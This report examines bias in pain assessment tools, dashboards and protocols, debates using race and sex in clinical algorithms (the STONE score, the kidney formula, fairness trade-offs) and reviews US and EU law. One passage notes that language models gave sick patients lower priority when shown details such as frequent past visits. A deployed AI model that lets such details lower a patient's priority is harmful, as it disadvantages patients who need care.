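Comparing a tool's effects on different groups of patients would take a large trial. Researchers often have to randomise whole clinics, because everyone in a practice can use the software once it is installed. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), for example, randomised 19 British general practices. Few practices would have enough patients from each minority group to show whether the tool helped each group equally.

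Other tools are at an earlier stage. *Digital health technologies and artificial intelligence for shared decision making* (2026) reports that a tool for predicting pain after surgery had limited accuracy for individual patients. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) compared a pain tool for nurses with past treatment decisions. This comparison checks whether the software works as designed, but a tool that matched past decisions perfectly would repeat any undertreatment in them.

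### Who recorded the number?

Clinicians and managers also use visual analytics, which are interactive charts and dashboards that help them explore data and make decisions. A chart can influence them without recommending anything.

In *When the Body Became Data*, Correll and Garrison (2024) argue from the history of medical illustration that pictures of the body are never neutral. X-rays, for example, quickly came to be seen as authoritative, though doctors at the time warned that they could miss fractures or appear to show ones that weren't there. A line of pain scores can look just as objective, even though a 4 on it may be what a hurried nurse wrote down for a patient who spoke little English.

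Correll and Garrison therefore want the designers of pain displays to draw on "situated knowledge", the philosopher Donna Haraway's idea that people know things from a particular position and in particular circumstances. This could mean showing who gave each score, who recorded it and whether an interpreter was present, and asking patients what the chart leaves out.

Correll and Garrison make a historical argument and did not test any pain display. They also attribute undertreatment to implicit bias more confidently than the evidence allows. More context isn't always better, either. Details such as "17 visits in the past 12 months" led language models to give sick patients lower priority, and a dashboard that displayed such details could affect clinicians the same way.

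### Averages and individuals

Charts that show only group averages may encourage people to blame a group for its worse results. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) reports four experiments in which crowdworkers saw charts of differences between groups in wages, income, literacy or life expectancy. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with personal explanations, such as that Group A works harder than Group D, and external ones, such as that Group A works in more expensive restaurants, although the charts supported neither kind.

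In the first experiment, 329 people saw either a bar chart of averages or a jitter plot, which has one dot per person. Those who saw the bar chart agreed with personal explanations about 7 points more. In the second experiment, with 434 people, agreement was also about 7 points higher when averages were shown as plain dots than when they were shown with prediction intervals, which give the range that covers most individuals.

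The third experiment compared prediction intervals with confidence intervals, which show how precisely researchers know the average. For a group of *n* people whose results have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% intervals are roughly:

$$\text{confidence: average} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{prediction: average} \pm 1.96 \times s$$

Suppose 900 patients in each of two groups rate their pain, and the averages are 6.0 and 5.6, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The confidence intervals, 5.9 to 6.1 and 5.5 to 5.7, do not overlap, while the prediction intervals, 2.1 to 9.9 and 1.7 to 9.5, overlap almost completely. A reader who mistakes the confidence intervals for prediction intervals could think that nearly everyone in one group is in more pain than anyone in the other. Holder and Xiong found that people who saw confidence intervals agreed with personal explanations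 about 5 points more.

These effects are small, and participants preferred external explanations whichever chart they saw. Most of the charts labelled the groups with letters, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about racial stereotypes. When the first experiment named racial groups, participants agreed less with both kinds of explanation, perhaps because they didn't want to seem prejudiced.

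Hospital charts should still show the average gap between groups alongside individual patients, because overlapping dots can make an unfair gap look trivial. Holder and Xiong themselves describe how a simple bar chart of promotion rates at NASA shocked its leaders and helped the engineer Christine Darden advance.

### Showing analysts what they missed

Someone exploring a dashboard can reach a skewed conclusion by looking at only some of the data. *Left, Right, and Gender* (Wall, Narechania and colleagues, 2021) tested interaction traces, which show users what data they have already examined. Each point on a chart turned a darker blue the more often the user had looked at it. A second display compared the user's attention with the whole dataset, for example by showing that half of the politicians they had examined were women, while women made up a third of those available.

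Fifty crowdworkers used a tool to choose ten films and ten fictional politicians for a committee. Those who saw a summary of their own behaviour before finalising their choices tended to revise the committee more, but not the films. Showing people their own behaviour did not make the committees more representative. It may even have strengthened some deliberate preferences, since people who weren't shown theirs spread their attention more evenly across party and gender. None of these findings is firm, because each group had only 11 to 14 people.

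The traces sometimes revealed plain mistakes. In an earlier laboratory session, one woman realised she had forgotten about a filter that removed everyone except Democrats. A hospital analyst could just as easily forget about a filter that removed patients with no pain score. But equal attention is a poor goal on a ward, because patients in severe pain should get more.

Clinicians took part in the experiments on advice but not in those on charts:

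| Study | Participants | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Cause of breathing failure |
| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians and 516 other people | Police or medical help |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Care for possible heart trouble |
| Holder and Xiong | Crowdworkers, 266 to 434 per experiment | Why groups differ |
| Wall and colleagues | 50 crowdworkers in the main experiment | Which politicians and films to choose |

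### Designing a pain dashboard

Suppose an emergency department wants a dashboard that helps staff notice untreated pain. A patient arrives at 14:00 and rates their pain 8, a nurse estimates it at 5, and the patient gets codeine at 14:50. Nobody asks about the pain again. The table gives one possible design and the evidence for each choice.

| What the dashboard shows | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
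| The patient's own 8, in the most prominent place | Only the patient feels the pain | The IASP says to respect the patient's report; the layout is untested |
| The nurse's 5, next to it | Reveals underassessment | Physicians underestimated Black patients' pain more often; showing both ratings is untested |
| "No score since 14:00" | Keeps missing scores from looking like an absence of pain | Nurses recorded fewer scores for women; the display is untested |
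| Time to first painkiller, with a dot for each patient and an average for each group | Shows both the gap and the overlap | Tested on crowdworkers, with other topics |
| A range around any software estimate | Warns staff when the software may be wrong | A small trial with pharmacists |
| Flags instead of instructions | Leaves room to reject bad advice | Tested on clinicians, in mental health emergencies |

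The nurse's rating is the riskiest choice. The nurse would have to enter it before asking the patient, or the two numbers might match for that reason alone. A nurse's 5 next to a patient's 8 could also give a doctor a reason to doubt the patient. Showing clinicians' ratings only as department totals might be safer.

Leaving out patients with missing pain scores can completely hide a gap in treatment. Suppose 100 patients from each of two groups are in severe pain, and staff record a score for 90 in group A and 60 in group B. They promptly treat 80% of the patients with a score but only 30% of those without one. A chart that includes only patients with scores would show 80% treated promptly in both groups. The true figures are 75% for group A and 60% for group B.

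The evidence for showing an uncertainty range comes from *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), a trial in which 30 pharmacists checked whether medicines had been dispensed correctly. Bad advice from the software lowered their accuracy when its uncertainty was hidden. Showing the uncertainty protected them from wrongly approving a medicine. Unlike a dispensed medicine, though, a pain score can't be checked against a right answer.

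Comparisons between groups also need a confidence interval, because one department sees few patients in a month. Suppose staff promptly treat 45 of 60 white patients (75%) and 12 of 20 Black patients (60%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 points lower for Black patients to 9 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the monthly numbers stayed the same for a year, the interval would run from 22 to 8 points lower, and the difference would be hard to dismiss as chance.

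### Do standard protocols narrow the gaps?

In *Standardized Order Sets Do Not Eliminate Racial or Ethnic Inequities*, Green, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested whether a protocol that treats everyone alike leaves less room for bias. They studied a North Carolina hospital that had introduced one standard set of pain orders after caesarean births, where junior doctors had usually used their own orders before. Under the new orders, every patient got paracetamol and an anti-inflammatory drug on a schedule, plus the opioid oxycodone as needed for pain scores above 7.

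Opioid use per patient in the first 24 hours fell from the equivalent of 7.0 oxycodone tablets to 2.7. But the racial gaps in pain checks and treatment barely changed. On the second day after the change, 40% of Black patients and 26% of white patients had severe pain. After adjustment, nurses checked Black patients' pain 5.6 times and gave them 3.6 tablets, compared with 6.3 checks and 4.4 tablets for white patients. Hispanic and Asian patients also got fewer checks and less opioid medication than white patients.

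The orders probably failed to close the gap because patients could get oxycodone only after staff had asked about their pain, and the orders did not specify how often to ask. Hospital policy required a check at least once per shift, whenever the patient requested one, and within an hour of any pain treatment. Some patients may also have declined the drug, but the records did not show whether they did.

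A second hospital had a similar result. In *Standardizing post‐cesarean analgesia regimens is insufficient at decreasing racial disparities*, Sibbald, Godecker and colleagues (2024) compared 2,009 patients before and after a standard protocol and concluded that the protocol was insufficient to reduce racial disparities.

Many emergency departments let nurses give certain painkillers before a doctor has seen the patient. *Structured Analgesia Pathways, Including Nurse-Initiated Approaches, for Acute Pain in Emergency Departments* (Khamees, Mohamedsaeed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of this and similar protocols and found that patients generally got pain relief sooner. None of the studies was randomised. The review did not set out to measure racial or sex gaps, which could stay the same even if everyone is treated faster.

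Nurses also decide when to use such a protocol. *Impact of Patients, Nurses, and Workload* (2026) studied 16,137 emergency patients at one hospital. 6.2% of patients refused the protocol, but nurses used it for only a third of those who consented. Nurses varied widely in how often they used it, and they used it less often for older patients.

A Dutch study, *Increased analgesia administration in emergency medicine after implementation of revised guidelines* (2016), found no link between patients' ethnicity or sex and whether they got pain relief under a nurse-led protocol. This doesn't show that the protocol closed a gap, because there may not have been one before. The German air rescue service also had a protocol, yet its doctors gave opioids to women less often than to men.

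Standardisation has worked better for some other kinds of care. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Universal testing reduces disparities in adolescent STI screening* (2025) reports that racial gaps in testing for two sexually transmitted infections disappeared when software prompted emergency staff to offer the test to every adolescent. Green and colleagues cite a protocol for severe bleeding after childbirth, used in 99 California hospitals, that reduced serious complications most among Black patients. Unlike offering a test, which staff can do once, pain care requires them to ask, judge and respond repeatedly.

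### Equity dashboards

An equity dashboard shows staff how their results differ between groups of patients. The one described in *Leveraging Learning Health Systems to Address Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026) covers American veterans' experiences of care. It colour-codes each minority group's result as better than, equivalent to or worse than white veterans' results. These categories are easy to scan, but they don't show how large each gap is or how much individuals vary.

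Clinicians interviewed for *Disparities and Equity Dashboards in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2023) thought that equity dashboards could motivate staff, especially if they showed problems that were easy to fix, but the interviews did not measure whether the dashboards had this effect.

*PAINED*, a trial by Children's National Research Institute, is testing the idea for children's pain. Emergency clinicians get monthly "Equity Report Cards" showing their department's results by race and ethnicity. Later, they also get advice on pain relief in the electronic record when a child may have appendicitis or a broken long bone. Introducing the two measures in stages could help separate their effects. The trial planned to include 22,032 participants and finish in August 2026. The institute also plans a trial with ambulance crews, *Use of Equity Report Cards to Mitigate Disparities in Emergency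 Medical Services*, which will use two years of earlier records to check whether any gap was already shrinking before the report cards began.

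## Should a tool use race or sex, and what does the law require?

Hospitals should record race and sex so that they can check whether a pain tool works equally well for everyone, but should not use them to adjust a patient's pain rating. It is harder to say whether a tool should use race and sex to make predictions, because they can either correct for gaps in the records or reproduce those gaps. The main American rule allows tools to use race and sex but requires hospitals to look for such tools and reduce the risk of discrimination.

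### Predicting, correcting and checking

A developer can use race or sex as an input to a prediction. For example, a model that predicts severe pain after surgery might use each patient's sex, age and operation, and learn from past cases how much weight to give each.

A correction changes a result by a set amount for one group, usually because researchers think the same measurement means something different in that group. Here & Now's *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) describes this as giving Black and white patients different scores for identical test results.

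A hospital can also keep race and sex out of the calculation and use them only to check the results, for example by comparing how often the tool misses severe pain in women and in men.

### Deleting race may not remove its influence

A model can often work out a patient's race from other information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to identify patients' self-reported race from scans. On chest X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, so differences in build don't explain the result. The models could still identify race after the researchers badly degraded the images, and nobody knows exactly what they detected.

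This doesn't prove that a model trained for another purpose uses race. But if race helps to predict the training label, training will tend to favour any input that indicates race. The cost algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients did not use race as an input. A hospital has to compare a model's results by race to find out whether race still influences it, so deleting race from the records would make the problem harder to detect.

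### The case for taking race out

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, listed race-adjusted tools from many branches of medicine and argued that they could direct care away from Black patients. One of them, the STONE score, estimates whether a patient with pain in the side has a kidney stone. It gives three points to anyone who isn't Black and two points to men.

The kidney stone patient from the language model audit had three hours of pain, along with vomiting and blood in the urine. That patient would score 8 as a Black woman, 10 as a Black man, 11 as a white woman and 13 as a white man. A score of 10 or more means a high chance of a stone, so only the Black woman would fall into the moderate category. Vyas and colleagues note that the score's developers didn't explain why Black patients would have fewer stones, and that a later test in other patients found that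 race did not predict stones.

Race is also a crude proxy for biology. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, from the American health policy organisation KFF, notes that genetic ancestry correlates poorly with social racial categories. If a racial difference in the data comes from unequal care, a formula that includes race treats that difference as biological.

Vyas and colleagues do not reject every use of race. They ask whether strong evidence supports a race adjustment, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether it would reduce or worsen inequality. The STONE score does badly on all three criteria.

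### The case for keeping it

Leaving race out can make a tool less accurate for the patients it is meant to protect. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that, among 77,836 adults, a reported family history of bowel cancer predicted the disease better in white people than in Black people. One possible reason is that families with less access to care know less about their relatives' diagnoses. A model without race underestimated Black people's risk. Adding race made the model more accurate for them and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could help them get screened.

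If staff record fewer pain scores for Black patients, a record showing no pain is weaker evidence that the patient has none when the patient is Black than when the patient is white. A model that includes race could adjust for this, but only if it were trained on a reliable measure of pain. A model trained on past prescriptions would use race to reproduce past undertreatment more accurately.

The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare*, a guide for hospitals that want to remove race from their tools, acknowledges the objection that removing race could make tools less precise and care worse. It recommends using the most relevant factors for each patient instead of broad racial categories. This is the better solution, but it only works if the hospital has recorded those factors.

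### What happened to the kidney formula

Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are failing. Doctors use a formula to convert the level into an estimate of kidney function. The 2009 version of the most common formula raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. For men with raised creatinine, the two versions are:

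$$\text{2009: } 141 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \text{ if Black}$$

$$\text{2021: } 142 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

American patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the formulas give these results:

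| Patient | 2009 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Any other man | 17.9 | 19.1 |

Under the old formula, the Black man would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. After 12 health systems in the Philadelphia area adopted the race-free formula, 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

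The new formula is fairer in that it gives the same answer for the same blood test, but it isn't more accurate for everyone. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed it, compared both versions with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula was typically 3.7 points too high for Black people and 0.5 points too high for others. The new one was 3.6 points too low for Black people and 3.9 points too high for others, so the gap between the groups' errors grew. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimate more accurate and narrowed that gap, so a better measurement helped more than either including or removing race.

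The change also affects pain relief, because ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys and the breakdown products of morphine build up when kidneys fail. A lower estimate of kidney function may lead doctors to reduce a dose or avoid a drug. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations urged the whole country to use the race-free formula for decisions about medication. This will make treatment safer for some Black patients, but could leave others with less pain relief than they could safely have.

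KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that progress is uneven, even for the kidney formula. In New York City, seven health systems removed race from one of three priority tools in a programme's first two years, according to the NYC Health Department's *CERCA Program Evaluation 2021–2023*. The California Health Care Foundation attributes slow progress to clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each controlling part of the process.

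### Why sex is a different argument

The 2021 kidney formula dropped race but kept sex. For a 55-year-old with a creatinine level of 3.6, it estimates kidney function at 14.3 for a woman and 19.1 for a man, because women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. Few researchers object to including sex, because the mechanism is plausible and the difference is large. Sex also affects which illnesses a patient can have. A tool that left out sex could miss an ectopic pregnancy in a woman with abdominal pain.

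Sex can stand in for something a doctor could measure directly, such as muscle mass. A muscular woman may get a misleading kidney estimate, and neither the male nor the female setting may suit a transgender patient who takes hormones. A plausible mechanism for one use of sex doesn't justify others, such as the extra points that the Opioid Risk Tool gives women who were abused as children.

A pain tool could reasonably use sex to suggest possible causes of abdominal pain. Women and Black patients are, on average, more sensitive to pain in laboratory tests. This means they feel more pain rather than exaggerating it, so the tool should not lower their ratings because of it. If the tool predicts pain for patients who can't speak, its developers should test whether adding race or sex makes it more accurate for each group, using patients' own ratings as the label wherever possible.

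### Three meanings of "fair"

Even people who agree on a tool's inputs may disagree about what counts as a fair result. A tool has equal treatment rates if it recommends treatment for the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if, in each group, it misses the same share of people who need treatment and wrongly flags the same share of those who don't. It is calibrated if patients with the same score are equally likely to be in severe pain whatever their group, so if 80% of white patients with a certain score are in severe pain, 80% of Black patients with that score are too.

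These standards conflict when recorded pain differs between groups. Suppose a hospital's records show severe pain in 50 of 100 patients in group A and 35 of 100 in group B. The hospital considers three versions of a tool that flags patients for strong pain relief. All three give the same results for group A.

| | Group A | Group B, calibrated | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal treatment rates |
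|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| Flagged patients in severe pain | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 28 (68%) | 30 (60%) |
| Unflagged patients in severe pain | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) | 7 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Share of severe pain missed | 20% | 43% | 20% | 14% |
| Share of other patients flagged | 20% | 8% | 20% | 31% |

The calibrated version's flags are equally reliable in both groups, but it misses severe pain more than twice as often in group B. Equalising the error rates removes that gap but makes flags less reliable for group B. Equalising treatment rates leads to even more unnecessary flags.

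Better programming can't remove the conflict unless the tool predicts perfectly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an equation. If *p* is the share of a group in severe pain, *v* the share of flagged patients who are in severe pain, and *m* the share of severe pain that the tool misses, then:

$$\text{share of other patients flagged} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

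If *v* is 80% and *m* is 20% in both groups, the tool must wrongly flag 20% of the other patients in group A but only 11% in group B, because *p* differs between the groups.

All of this assumes the records are right. Suppose 50 patients in group B were in severe pain, but staff recorded lower scores for 15 of them. The calibrated version flags only 25 people in group B, so it misses at least half of those in severe pain. It would still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same records.

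A hospital can compare treatment rates between groups without knowing who is in pain, so a difference in those rates is a useful warning sign when the hospital doesn't trust its pain records. But equal treatment rates are a poor target if one group has more pain. For a pain tool, the most useful comparison is probably the share of patients reporting severe pain whom the tool misses in each group. Equalising that share may require a lower cutoff for one group, which means using race or sex to decide who gets flagged.

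### The law in December 2026

| Law or guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools (US) | In force |
| Title VI rules on unintended discriminatory effects (US health department) | Withdrawn in July 2026 |
| Disclosure rules for predictive tools in health records (US) | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| Food and Drug Administration guidance on decision software (US) | Current, but not binding |
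| AI Act duties for high-risk medical devices (EU) | Adopted, but not yet applicable |
| Implicit bias training requirements (some US states) | In force |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

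Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty clearly covers the STONE score. It would also cover the cost algorithm, which used age and sex, even though the algorithm's racial bias came from its training label. The duty would not cover a tool that used none of the listed traits, but the general ban would still apply.

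A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions that the Federal Register (2026) lists as struck down. It is less clear how strictly the department will enforce that section. The American College of Radiology points to changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance resources.

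Another change may weaken the rule's protection against racial bias. Section 1557 relies for that protection on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department's Title VI regulations used to cover practices with a discriminatory purpose or effect. In July 2026, the department removed the provisions on effects without first asking for public comment, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

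This change matters because most biased pain tools would probably discriminate by accident. It also makes some remedies riskier. According to Lucas (2026), in *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights*, the director of the department's civil rights office said the office would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A hospital that set a lower cutoff for Black patients to equalise error rates would be using race on purpose, and someone could challenge that as intentional discrimination.

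### The end of the AI label

Since January 2025, developers of certified health-records software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The 31 include whether the tool uses demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that this information could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule.

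The same office issued a final rule in October 2026 that removes both the disclosures and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators were responsible for safety. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power to get them.

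Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for certain treatments, including some spinal injections for pain, shows why outside checks are useful. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records. But overall approval rates can't show whether wrongful refusals affected one group more than another.

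### Medical devices in America and Europe

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians can be exempt if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations. An app that reads pain from a patient's face would probably count as a device. Software that suggests codeine for a pain score of 5 and shows the guideline behind the suggestion might not. The FDA revised its guidance on this boundary in January 2026 and left more software outside its oversight. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, it recommended that developers test performance in different demographic groups.

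The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk in most medical devices that need outside certification. Developers will have to examine their data for bias and provide for human oversight. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process data on ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

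### State laws on bias training

California, Illinois, Maryland and Michigan are among the states that require implicit bias training for at least some health workers, though evidence that it changes care is limited. California requires continuing medical education courses to cover the subject. Azadeh Khatibi, a doctor who teaches such courses, and the campaign group Do No Harm sued, arguing that the state was forcing instructors to express views they don't hold. A federal appeals court ruled against them in July 2025 on the grounds that the courses are government speech, without deciding whether implicit bias causes unequal treatment.
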